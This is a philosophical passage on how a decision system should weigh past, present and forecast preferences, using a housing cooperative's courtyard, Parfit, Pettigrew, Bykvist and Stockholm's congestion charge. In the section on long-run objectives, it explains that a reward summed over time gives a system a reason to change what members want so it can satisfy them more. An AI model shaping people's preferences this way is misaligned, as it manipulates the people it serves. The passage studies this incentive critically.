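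The 2021 ratings probably include both kinds. A household that rated parking highly because it had two cars probably did not mean the rating to count after it sold both. Another household may have wanted spaces for visiting carers as a matter of principle. Suppose the cooperative could identify and drop the conditional ratings that have lapsed, and the remaining ratings had the same averages as before. If half of the 2021 ratings remained, mixed use would still win, with 10 points to the playground's 9. If fewer than a quarter remained, the playground would win. The result therefore depends on how many of the ratings were conditional, which the 2021 survey did not record. The cooperative could include the question in its next survey: "Should this answer still count if you later change your mind?"

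Some people would say yes, but it's doubtful that their answers should count for much. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a fund for it. His strongest wishes throughout are that Venice should survive and that he should help save it, and neither wish is conditional. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If strength and duration both count, his fifty years of concern may outweigh everything he wants in the few years he has left, which would make it irrational for him to stop paying.

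He may have stopped because he no longer thinks Venice is worth the effort. In that case, Parfit thinks he can usually ignore the earlier wish, since it rested on a judgement he now rejects. But people also lose interest in things without thinking any less of them. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He stopped wanting to write poetry without ever deciding that it was less worthwhile, and he finds it hard to believe that the old wish gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

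I think this is the best evidence against counting dropped preferences, because the wish to be a poet was strong, long-lasting and unconditional, and no later judgement discredited it.

 

Philosophers still disagree about whether satisfying a preference someone no longer holds benefits them. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that it does, by making their earlier life go better. *Past Desires and Well-Being*, a talk in an Oxford podcast series, argues against counting such preferences, including unconditional ones. Bykvist takes a position in between, that satisfying an earlier preference can improve a life as a whole without improving any particular moment of it. One of Bykvist's examples is a writer who finishes a great work and falls into a coma just before it is published. Publication plausibly makes the writer's life better. But the writer never turned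 against the work, so the example better supports counting preferences that people can no longer hold than preferences they have given up.

Dismissing past preferences just because nobody holds them now also casts doubt on future preferences, which, as Parfit points out, nobody holds now either. If the cooperative ignores the 2021 ratings for this reason alone, it will need some other reason to take the 2031 forecast seriously.

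### Members who have left or died

Many preferences lapse when a household moves out or a resident dies, even though nobody has changed their mind, because those preferences depended on living there. A household that wanted somewhere to park has no use for the space once it lives across town. But one that planted an oak in the courtyard may want the tree to stand regardless of who lives there.

Simply adding the surveys ignores this difference. If 60 of the 100 households left between 2021 and 2026 and 60 new ones arrived, the total combines 200 ratings from 160 households. The 40 that stayed count twice. The households that left supply 30 per cent of the ratings for a courtyard they will probably never use. The people who planted the oak count no more than the people who wanted to park.

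Parfit discusses a theory on which a person's self-interest depends on whether they succeed in what they try to do with their own life. On this theory, a flood that destroys Venice after someone's death makes their life worse if they spent fifty years trying to save the city, because their life's work was in vain, but not if they merely hoped it would survive. Parfit thinks both this claim and its denial are defensible. If the cooperative followed this theory, it would give more weight to a dead resident who spent years on the garden than to one who only filled in the survey.

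Parfit's doubts about the poet don't settle what we owe the dead. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper examines an argument that seems to show that if we ignore wishes we no longer care about, we should also be indifferent to how events after our death affect our wishes. He finds that the argument equivocates, and that Parfit can accept its premise without its conclusion.

Some living members can no longer form a considered view, for example because of dementia. *Remaining True to Ourselves* argues that in some such cases a person's former values can be relevant to their present interests, but it gives neither the past nor the present perspective exclusive authority. If a resident had always loved quiet but now enjoys watching children play, the system would have to consider both preferences.

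### Promises and requests to be refused

In the burial example, Bostrom specifies that nobody promised Simbad anything. A promise would have changed the case, because it gives the recipient a claim that doesn't depend on how strongly anyone wanted anything. For example, the cooperative promised four parking spaces to residents who can't walk far. If four such households rate parking at 10, they add 0.4 points to the average of 100 households, and the others can easily outvote them. If those residents release the cooperative from its promise, it no longer owes them the spaces, even though the 2021 survey still shows a 9 for parking. A system that has to keep promises should therefore record them separately, as limits on what it may choose, rather than try to recover them from old ratings.

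People can also ask a system to ignore what they will want later. The computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user, also called Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future orders for fast food. When she later tries to order a burger, the assistant has to go against either her earlier preference or her present one. Her earlier preference has an advantage over the young Parfit's wish to be a poet, because Alice foresaw this conflict and decided in advance which preference the assistant should follow. She needed the request only for moments like this, so it was pointless if the assistant gives in.

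But Alice may really have changed her mind, perhaps because she made the request during a diet that has since ended. The order doesn't show whether she has, and asking her then won't help much, because someone who craves a burger will cancel the rule. The assistant could delay any cancellation by a day, by which time a craving will usually have passed but a new view about her diet should remain. Alice could also set an end date when she makes the request. A mistake does her little harm, since she can still walk to the restaurant, whereas the cooperative's residents can't build their own playground if the system refuses to.

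Groups can make similar requests, but not every member will have made them. Suppose 60 of the 100 households vote that the system should refuse any later request to spend the roof fund on a party. The 40 that voted against never asked to be refused. If 20 of the 60 then move out and new households replace them, only 40 of the current households made the request. Those 40 are in Alice's position, but for the other 60, the refusal enforces somebody else's past preference.

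## Acting on preferences that members are expected to have

Nobody will use the new courtyard until after the 2026 survey, and by 2036 that survey will be ten years old. The cooperative could go by its forecast for 2031 instead. It would then plant the quiet garden, which has a forecast rating of 9, although present households give it only 4.

One good reason to consider expected preferences is that people's enjoyment of the courtyard depends on what they want while they are using it. A household that moves in during 2032 will live with the decision for four years without having had a vote on it. People also often judge something better once they have lived with it. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform what a person knows and values. A system that anchors people to their current values may keep them from having such experiences.

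### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial in which drivers paid to enter the city centre. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the small Green party forced the trial through in exchange for supporting the national government, despite public opposition and the mayor's promise not to introduce a charge. Jonas Eliasson, the scheme's architect, reports in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* that just before the trial, 34% of people said they would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge. He adds that traffic into the centre fell by 22% during the trial, and that 53% voted in favour in a referendum that September.

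A system that served current preferences in 2005 would not have run the trial. But the rise in support may be smaller than it looks, since another poll before the trial had 43% in favour, and poll respondents and voters aren't always the same people. It's also unclear how much of the change came from experience. In a county-wide survey described in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, almost half of respondents said their attitude had changed, mostly for the better, but newspapers became more positive at the same time.

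Later approval can also reinforce itself. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, the transport economist Maria Börjesson describes a "feedback loop" in which people who like a charge are more likely to believe that it works, and people who believe that it works like it more. Approval isn't guaranteed, though. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, note that support has grown substantially in many cities after a charge began, but opinion in Gothenburg was still evenly split a year after the city introduced one.

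The Stockholm vote is better evidence than most because it was held after the trial had ended and traffic had almost returned to its old level. Voters had lived with the charge and then without it again, so they weren't just approving of whatever was in place when they voted.

### What a long-run objective rewards

Kulkarni and Neth work out what a system should maximise when it plans for a group whose preferences will change. As in Parkes and Procaccia's model, the state is the current profile, but here each member has a utility for every option instead of only a ranking. The reward R(U, a) is the value of choosing option a when the profile is U. Kulkarni and Neth place four conditions on it:

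- If every member has a higher utility for x than for y, x earns a higher reward.
- Whether x earns more than y depends only on members' utilities for x and y.
- The order of the options stays the same if someone multiplies all utilities by the same positive number, or adds a constant to all of one member's utilities. The system can therefore compare how much different people gain from having x rather than y, but not how well off they are.
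- The order also stays the same if members swap utilities with each other, so it doesn't matter who holds which preference.

They prove that a reward meets these conditions exactly when it puts the options in the same order as the sum of members' utilities. They write such a reward as

R(U, a) = f(U₁(a) + U₂(a) + … + Uₙ(a))

where f is any function that increases with the sum. To plan over time, they assume that the value of following a policy π from state s is the reward now plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow:

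V(π, s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(π, s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. V is therefore the expected total of discounted rewards, and the best policy is the one with the highest V.

Suppose that, for each member, option x is worth 2 now and 1 in every later period, while y is worth 1 now and 3 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later periods have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the reward is the plain sum, x is worth 2 + 9 = 11 per member and y is worth 1 + 27 = 28. The total for y is higher whenever the discount factor is above one third. The best policy therefore chooses y even though every member prefers x today. This is why Kulkarni and Neth apply the Pareto principle to the reward at each step but not to the policy's choices.

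In this model, a state consists only of members' preferences, so an option's value depends only on what members want when the system chooses it. If their preferences were the same next year, every option would be worth exactly as much as it is now. The later gain from y can therefore come only from leading members to want things that the system can satisfy more fully, not from a physical change, such as a planted tree growing to give shade. Nobody has shown that changing members' preferences in this way is an improvement for them, and it gives the system a reason to influence what they want. A designer could add physical facts to the state, such as the condition of the courtyard, so that the system can distinguish giving people better things from changing what they want.

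The four conditions also do not determine which long-run policy is best, because each concerns the order of options under a given profile, whereas a long-run plan trades rewards under one profile against rewards under another. Suppose a designer adds 5 points to the reward for every option whenever most members favour gardens. The order of the options within each profile stays the same, so the reward still meets all four conditions, but the best policy may now be to turn members into garden lovers. Kulkarni and Neth's formula excludes this by using the same f for every profile, which is a further assumption. Even then, the result depends on f. If the reward is the square of the summed utilities, y wins at any discount factor above about 0.27, but if it is the square root, y wins only above about 0.36.

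Discounting is also hard to reconcile with giving future members a say. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a household's rating in 2035 counts about 39% as much as the same rating in 2026. One could defend the lower weight if forecasts for 2035 are less reliable, but not by claiming that people who arrive later matter less. Kulkarni and Neth leave the choice of discount factor open.

### Which later preferences?

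"What members will want in 2031" can mean at least three things. A do-nothing forecast predicts what they will want if the courtyard stays as it is. Option-by-option forecasts predict what they will want after each possible decision. Later endorsement is narrower and covers only how members will rate what the cooperative actually did.

Suppose the cooperative's 2031 forecast is a do-nothing forecast, so the garden wins with 9 points to the playground's 3. Suppose also that households would rate the playground 10 after living beside one and the garden 9 after living beside one, and that neither of the other uses would score as high. Later endorsement then favours the playground. The table adds invented ratings for the option the cooperative did not choose.

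| What the cooperative does in 2026 | Playground in 2031 | Garden in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the courtyard as it is | 3 | 9 |
| Builds a playground | 10 | 6 |
| Plants a garden | 2 | 9 |

The bottom two rows show the forecast for each option. Households are expected to prefer whichever use the cooperative builds, so the forecasts alone don't determine which use to choose. If the system adds up the two ratings for each use, the garden scores higher, 15 to 12. If it counts only the rating each use would get after being built, the playground scores higher, 10 to 9.

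The do-nothing forecast prevents the system from improving an option's score by changing people's minds. But it describes preferences that members will have only if the cooperative does nothing. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that what someone ought to do for their own sake depends on how they feel about a life while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. If that also holds for groups, the playground's score of 3 is no reason for or against building one.

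A group differs from a single person, however, because the decision can change who belongs to it. Suppose the cooperative builds the playground, 20 households that rate it 2 move out because of the noise, and 20 households that rate it 10 replace them. The mean rating rises by 1.6 points, which is more than the playground's lead over the garden, although nobody has come to like the playground more. A later survey would leave out the people who disliked the decision most.

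### Being glad afterwards

Later endorsement could mean that people prefer what they have to the alternative, or that they like what they have. The difference matters in a case Bykvist discusses. Someone considering marriage knows that if they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their own falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If they stay single, they will have lower standards and prefer to be married, so they would endorse neither choice in the first sense.

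In the reverse case, a philosopher who can either take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden will come to prefer whichever life they choose. A test based on whether people will prefer what they have excludes both options in the marriage case and allows both in the career case, so it doesn't help them choose in either.

Bykvist's solution is to ask how much the person would favour each life while leading it. In one of his examples, a person leading the first life rates it −2 and the alternative 0. If they led the second life, they would rate it 6 and the alternative 8. They would prefer the other life either way, but they would dislike the first life and like the second, so the second is better for them. In the courtyard case, this method selects the playground. The method requires a 10 from people who live beside a playground to mean the same as a 10 from people who live beside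 a garden. Bykvist also assumes that people's attitudes stay constant throughout each life, and accepts that the theory doesn't deal with conflicts over time.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, looks at later approval as a test of government policy. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge afterwards, on reflection, that it had made them better off. Pettigrew tries this on two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child:

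| | Value of being child-free | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If they don't adopt, neither person's values change. A government that nudged Happy Parent into adopting would pass the test, but only because adopting had changed what this person wanted. The test could instead require people to approve both before and after. That would block the nudge for Happy Parent but allow it for Unhappy Parent, who wants a child beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Yet Unhappy Parent has gone from a life they valued at 120 to one they value at 12.

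Unhappy Parent is a problem for the view that a decision is settled when earlier and later preferences agree. A group could be in the same position if households preferred the playground both before and after it was built, but living beside it made them like the courtyard less, whatever it was used for. Pettigrew responds by combining the person's earlier and later values, using weights that the person sets, and asking both before and after the decision whether the combined values favour the nudge. If Unhappy Parent gives three quarters of the weight to the present self, parenthood scores 99 before the decision and a child-free life scores 120, so the nudge is not legitimate. For Happy Parent, parenthood scores 38 and a child-free life scores 12.

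People can also be glad of a bad decision. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around 40, but there is no such risk if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child and be glad she had them, but expecting to be glad is a bad reason not to wait. Residents can also grow attached to a courtyard, especially if they helped to plant it, and their later ratings would partly measure that attachment.

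*Constructive Alignment* uses later approval as a limit on what a system may do, and calls it "reflective endorsement". At some final time T, the person looks back on the whole path τ with the preferences θ_T that they have by then. Their dissatisfaction must stay within a tolerance ε:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer a readily available change to the path. Suppose we measure it as their rating of the best alternative minus their rating of what they have. In Bykvist's numerical example, both lives then have a dissatisfaction of 2, so any tolerance for dissatisfaction allows both or neither, even though the person likes one life and dislikes the other. In Unhappy Parent, dissatisfaction after adopting is zero. The condition protects people against regret but not against a change that leaves them valuing everything less.

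The result also depends on T. A family might be delighted with the playground in 2029, when its children are four and six, and tired of the noise by 2036. *Constructive Alignment* mentions requiring approval over a period instead. It also proposes a separate limit on how far a system may shift people's preferences. Without that limit, a system could satisfy the condition by changing people's preferences so that they approve when they look back.

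Pettigrew also objects to letting later approval justify a decision because a government that shapes its citizens' values is abusing its power, even if they endorse their new values on reflection. The same goes for other actors with a lot of power over people's lives. A system that manages a courtyard has little such power, but an assistant that someone consults about everything may have a great deal.

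### How wrong the forecast could be

Every forward-looking rule needs a forecast, and the best choice can depend on how much the designer trusts it. Suppose the do-nothing forecast is right with probability p, and that otherwise households will still have their 2026 preferences in 2031. The expected rating is then 8 − 5p for the playground, 7 − p for mixed use and 4 + 5p for the garden. The playground has the highest expected rating if p is below 25%, mixed use if p is between 25% and 50%, and the garden if p is above 50%.

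The simplest forecast continues the trend. Between 2021 and 2026, the playground's rating rose from 2 to 8 and parking's fell from 9 to 3. Another five years at that rate would put the playground at 14 and parking at −3, on a scale from 0 to 10. Even if the system capped the ratings, it would predict that the playground will stay in first place. The cooperative's forecast has the playground falling to 3, so it must be based on something other than the trend, such as the ages of the children in the building.

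In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods of anticipating moral change over much longer periods. They trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for people of the time. They compared AI systems that followed the values of the current century with systems that projected past changes forward, and scored each system on how close it came to later values. With one training method, following current values scored 31.7 at best, ahead of a simpler projection (31.3) and a more elaborate one (30.1). With another, the more elaborate projection did best, scoring 29.5.

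This is weak evidence about real people. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say that their stand-ins had limited success in reflecting historical trends. Still, anyone who proposes to act on a forecast of people's values should first show that it is more accurate than assuming those values won't change.

How hard it is to predict preferences depends on how they change. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, the conditions to which people's values adapt change in small random steps, with occasional large shocks. If the steps are random, there is no trend to continue, and the present is the best guide to the future. If there is a steady drift, which they assume in some of their calculations, continuing the trend makes sense. Neither method predicts shocks. If there is a 5% chance each year of a shock, such as the local school closing, there is a 40% chance of at least one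 during the courtyard's ten years.

Members can also predict their own preferences, but they may expect too little change. In a study reported in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants recalled their values changing by an average of 1.61 points over the past ten years and expected them to change by 1.09 over the next ten. Chinese participants recalled a change of 1.18 and expected 1.10, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups expected about the same amount of change and differed mainly in how much they recalled, so the British participants may have underestimated how much they would change or overestimated how much they already had.

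### Speaking for people who have not moved in

Most of the households that will live in the building in 2031 may already live there. If 20 of the 100 current households are replaced by then, the system can ask the other 80 now and has to estimate only the newcomers' preferences. The 20 new households can change the difference between two uses' mean ratings by at most two points in either direction. If 60 households are replaced, the newcomers can change it by up to six points, and the result depends largely on guesses about what they will want.

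One way to predict someone's preferences is to look at similar people. Pettigrew considers whether a government may nudge someone who hasn't yet formed a view because nearly everyone like them who has thought about it wants the same thing. He rejects the objection that this treats people as products of their characteristics, since predicting that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain doesn't deny that they are free to choose. By the same reasoning, the cooperative could use the ratings of households that moved in recently, or ask people in similar buildings that already have a playground or a garden. People in those buildings can also help predict later endorsement, because they have lived with the result. But those who chose to live beside a playground probably like playgrounds more than most people do.

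Language models might also stand in for future members. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes training models to represent particular people in a group seeking consensus. These people already exist, so researchers can compare each model's output with what the person wants. Nobody can make that comparison for a household that will arrive in 2032. If the model gets the household's preferences wrong, the household can't object until the cooperative has built the courtyard.

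Models can misjudge even people whom pollsters can reach. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared nine language model set-ups with polls from the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how many people had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, and the median estimate was about 10 to 15 percentage points too high. Internet access didn't reliably improve the estimates. These were 2024 models answering plain questions, and newer ones may do better. But Parikh and colleagues could find the error only because the polls existed. Liu and colleagues found that models match the latest opinion surveys better than older ones, so a model playing a resident of 2036 may repeat today's views.

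The cooperative can test its method by using only what it knew in 2021 to predict the 2026 ratings. It can also hold a trial, as Stockholm did. It could install movable play equipment for one summer and benches and planters for the next, let households rate both uses after living with them, and remove everything before the vote. The trial would delay the vote by two years. It would replace part of the forecast with experience, but only for the people who already live there.

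## Weighing preferences from several times together

A trial would improve the forecast, but the 2021 survey, the 2026 survey and the forecast could still favour three different uses of the courtyard. If the cooperative thinks all three matter, it has to decide how much weight to give each. Equal weights lead to mixed use, but the cooperative could choose other weights.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew works out how one person could combine values from different times. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group and eventually hands that power to the next self, as he explains in a 2021 Open for Debate piece of the same title.

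### One life, several selves

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5, because she wants some freedom in her job. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and will value police work at 10 and conservation at 1. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay as they are. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of α, her future self 1 − α and her past selves nothing. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation scores 5 whatever α is. She should join the police if α is below five sevenths, or about 71%.

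The general rule is a weighted average:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here s is a whole possible history, including how the person's values develop in it. Uᵢ(s) is how much the self at time i values that history, and the weights add up to 1. The person chooses the option with the highest expected U. A history's value depends only on the selves who exist in it, so the calculation never includes the value of 1 that Aneri would give to conservation if she became a police officer.

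The rule averages the values of the person's selves at different times but uses only the present self's beliefs about how likely each history is. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the present self relies on its best estimate, which already takes account of what the others believe. They could complain if it relied only on its own values.

### Three ways to avoid averaging

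Pettigrew first considers whether values really change. Suppose someone likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday has to order a tub for Friday. They should order chocolate. They value the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the source of that pleasure changes. One could treat every apparent change of values this way, by supposing that people always value getting what they prefer at the time. That amounts to counting only now-for-now preferences.

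Pettigrew objects that this approach ignores long projects. While Chinara writes a novel, she strongly wants to have written one but doesn't much value the writing itself, and she will lose that wish once she finishes. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it isn't irrational for her to start. The approach also makes it too easy to abandon one's values, since Aneri would have to join the police even if that would satisfy her later self only very slightly more than working in conservation would satisfy her present self.

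Another approach is to follow people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, Giang values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so perhaps he should spend time with a friend who values it. This works for Giang, but these preferences can change too, and then we must again decide which ones should count. Pettigrew also sees no reason why they should always take priority. Someone who dislikes their own taste in television could change the taste or stop disliking it.

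The last alternative treats a change in values as a change of mind about what is objectively valuable. A person could then treat their future values as evidence, as they would treat the opinion of someone better informed. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others. But this approach also requires a fact about exactly how much better a life in physics is than a life in a band, and he finds that implausible. In the courtyard case, there would have to be a correct rating for a playground, which each survey would estimate.

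### Why an average?

A group could combine rankings instead of ratings, but rankings leave out how strongly people feel. In an example of Pettigrew's, three voters rate option a at 10, 4 and 7, and option b at 1, 5 and 3. Three other voters rate option a at 5, 1 and 6, and option b at 4, 10 and 4. Both groups have the same rankings, with two voters preferring option a and one preferring option b. But option a has the higher average rating in the first group (7 to 3), while option b has the higher average in the second (6 to 4).

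A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s also limits rules that use only rankings. With three or more options, no such rule can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and make the group's order of two options depend only on how members order those two. The theorem doesn't apply to Pettigrew's rule because that rule uses the strength of each preference.

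That still leaves many ways to combine strengths. Pettigrew supports averaging with a principle he calls "minimal mutilation" and a dominance argument. Two of the courtyard uses illustrate how a dominance argument works. In 2026 the playground is rated 8 and the garden 4, while the forecast ratings are 3 and 9. Suppose the cooperative adopted the higher rating for each use, 8 and 9. On a graph with one axis for each use, that point is 5 units from both the 2026 ratings and the forecast. The plain average, 5.5 and 6.5, is only about 3.5 units from each. In general, if a set of group ratings isn't a weighted average of the members' ratings, some weighted average is closer to every member's ratings.

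This doesn't determine the weights, and it assumes that closeness is what matters. Someone who thinks no self should suffer badly for another's benefit has a reason to reject averaging, since 10 and 0 have the same average as 5 and 5.

### Is a 9 in 2021 worth more than an 8 in 2026?

Averaging also requires every self's values to be on the same scale. Offering gambles can measure a single self's values. If a household is indifferent between a garden for certain and an equal chance of its favourite and least favourite uses, it values the garden halfway between the two. But this method doesn't fix the zero point or the size of the unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it can't show whether a household cared more about parking in 2021 than it does about the playground now.

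The economist John Harsanyi proposed asking someone to imagine being each person in turn and say which situation they would rather be in. Pettigrew doubts that this works in the cases that matter most. For example, someone without children may be unable to judge whether losing a job now would be worse than being a parent whose child loses a job.

A simpler method, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. In the courtyard example, mixed use gets 2.05 points over the three dates and the playground gets 1.38. But the scale depends on the worst option people have in mind. Pettigrew imagines someone who keeps thinking up more horrible outcomes, each of which replaces the last at the bottom of the scale. Adding an option nobody wants to a survey can change the scale in the same way. If the other two dates share the remaining weight equally, the playground wins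 when the 2026 survey gets more than 69% of the weight. If that survey had also listed a waste depot, and every household had rated it 0, the threshold would rise to 78%.

Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods works for different selves, but that a related method works by matching intervals on their scales. The cooperative could try something similar by asking the same few reference questions in every survey, such as how bad a week without hot water would be. It could then rescale the courtyard ratings so that the differences between the reference answers match across surveys. This would help only if households' feelings about hot water had changed less than their feelings about the courtyard.

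### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks the present self has a duty to give every other self at least some weight, because it is choosing for the whole person. The duty lapses if the present self finds another self's values morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now thinks that eating meat is seriously wrong can ignore an earlier self who valued it. A past self may deserve more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Future selves may also deserve more weight if the decision will affect them especially strongly. After meeting these duties, the present self can favour the selves it identifies with or divide the weight equally. Bostrom's proposal to weigh preferences by how long people held them would leave much less freedom in choosing the weights.

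Not all of these reasons apply to a group. Households that paid to resurface the courtyard in 2021 made a sacrifice, and future residents will have to live with the result. But a household that left in 2023 isn't an earlier self of the one that replaced it, so there must be some other reason to count its preferences, such as what it paid.

Burri's main objection in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) is that the theory gives people little guidance, because it puts almost no rational limit on the weights, which often decide the result. Burri discusses Fernando, who can make a binding choice to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew suggests that Fernando can reasonably favour his present self, to which he is psychologically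 closer, and so choose charity.

Burri then reverses the case, so that Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her morally better later values. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that consideration and many others, so Burri thinks it offers useful pointers and little more. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

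This objection also applies to groups. Residents who disagree about parking will disagree about how much the 2021 survey should count, for the same reasons. But they can at least discuss the weights before they know which use the weights will favor.

### How much the weights matter for the courtyard

In the courtyard example, mixed use wins under most reasonable weights. Let w be the weight on the 2026 survey, with the rest split equally between the 2021 survey and the forecast. The playground then scores 2.5 + 5.5w and mixed use scores 6 + w, so the playground wins only if w is above seven ninths, or about 78%. By the same method, parking wins only if the 2021 survey gets more than 60% of the weight, and the garden wins only if the forecast gets more than 57%. If someone picked the three weights at random, with every split equally likely, mixed use would win about 60% of the time.

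Residents could therefore disagree a good deal about the weights and still agree on mixed use. This depends on having an option that people rate fairly highly at every date. If people had rated mixed use two points lower each time, the garden would have won under equal weights.

The result also depends on using the do-nothing forecast. Pettigrew's rule would instead use the ratings of people who had lived with each use. Suppose that in 2031 they would rate the playground 10 and mixed use 8. The playground would then lead in both 2026 and 2031, and mixed use would lead only in the 2021 survey. If the two later dates had equal weight, mixed use would beat the playground only if 2021 had more than 27% of the total weight. With all three dates weighted equally, mixed use would still lead by 21 points to 20, but a small reduction in the weight of 2021 would put the playground ahead.

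### A hundred households

To extend the rule to a group, the system gives a weight to each household's rating at each date. If every household has the same weight, and all of them weigh the dates the same way, the system can average over households or dates first and get the same result.

Household turnover complicates the weighting. If 60 households were replaced between the two surveys, the households that left would supply 30% of the ratings, but weighting every household equally would give them 37.5% of the total weight.

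The size of the group can change too. Pettigrew notes that making the weights add up to 1 may be implausible when histories contain different numbers of selves. Suppose one plan for the building would house 100 households that rate it 7, and another would house 120 that rate it 6.9. Averaging ranks the smaller building higher by a tenth of a point, although the larger one has a total of 828 points to 700.

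When members' beliefs also conflict, averaging their values can overrule a unanimous group. In an example from Pettigrew's book, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both women value staying at home at 0. Maura values a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and Noni's values are the reverse. Each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects a value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and wants to go. But the average of their values is −1 for either kind of film, so under a rule that averages values they would stay at home.

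Pettigrew accepts this result because the agreement rests on contradictory beliefs. But the rule gives this result only if the listed outcomes distinguish the two kinds of film. If the only outcome listed is "see *Washington*", both give it 1, and under the rule they should go. He therefore wants outcomes described in enough detail to include everything any self cares about. The same problem could arise with mixed use if half the residents expect mostly flower beds and the other half mostly swings. A system should show people a plan of the courtyard before asking them to rate it.

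### Who gets to choose the weights?

A designer who chooses the weights can sometimes choose the outcome. Different weights could make any of the four uses win. Pettigrew thinks a government that nudges someone should respect that person's own weights, even if officials think the person is irrationally neglecting their future self.

Following that principle, the cooperative could let each household decide how much its own earlier and expected ratings count. Suppose half the households put all the weight on 2026 and the other half divide it equally among the three dates. If the two halves have the same average ratings, 2026 gets two thirds of the total weight, and mixed use still wins. But this leaves out people who will move in later, unless somebody sets weights for them.

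Households could also choose weights tactically. Pettigrew can set this worry aside for one person because a person's selves at different times don't vote, but households do. A household that wants a playground now has good reason to put all its weight on 2026. The cooperative could reduce the temptation by agreeing on weights before a survey and using the same ones for several decisions. A household that couldn't predict which weights would help it would have more reason to choose ones it thought fair.

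### Keeping score over time

Weighted averages treat a gain for one person as making up for an equal loss to another, so they can leave the same people dissatisfied year after year. Klassen and colleagues propose a more general way to judge a series of decisions, which they call a temporal pluralism scheme. It has three parts:

- A status function takes the history so far and gives a number for how well it has gone for each stakeholder.
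- An aggregation function combines those numbers, across people and times, into one score.
- A filter picks out the moments at which the numbers count.

In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. Each friend's status is the number of times the group has eaten at that friend's favourite type of restaurant. The filter checks these numbers after every ten dinners, and the aggregation function multiplies them together. For the same total, balanced numbers give a higher score, since 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 1, and a single zero makes the score zero.

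Suppose each of the five friends likes a different type of restaurant and the group has twenty dinners. If each friend gets two favourites in each set of ten, everyone has 2 at the first check and 4 at the second, and the score is 2⁵ × 4⁵ = 32,768. If the numbers at the first check are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the assistant brings everyone to 4 by the second, the score is 18,432. A filter that checked only after the twentieth dinner would give the two histories the same score. One that checked after every dinner would give both a score of zero, because after the first dinner four friends have had nothing they like. Klassen and colleagues accept that checking at every step can make a high score impossible.

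The assistant also has to keep a record of whose favourites it has already booked. Using only the friends' current tastes, it couldn't tell whose favourites it had booked less often.

### Adding and multiplying in a different order

The example treats each friend at each check as a separate individual. Klassen and colleagues mention that a scheme could instead combine each person's numbers over time and then combine across people, or combine across people first and then over time. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose two people live through two periods. Under plan X, one gets 4 and then 0, and the other gets 0 and then 4. Under plan Y, each gets 1 in both periods.

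| Method | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over time, then multiply across people | 16 | 4 |
| Multiply across people in each period, then sum | 0 | 2 |
| Multiply all four numbers | 0 | 1 |
| Sum all four numbers | 8 | 4 |

Summing each person's numbers across periods before multiplying assumes that a good period makes up for a bad one for the same person. This is plausible for restaurants, where a disappointing dinner matters little if next week's is excellent. Multiplying within each period makes each period fair on its own. This suits cases where people can't wait, such as winter heating, because a warm home in January doesn't make up for a freezing one in December.

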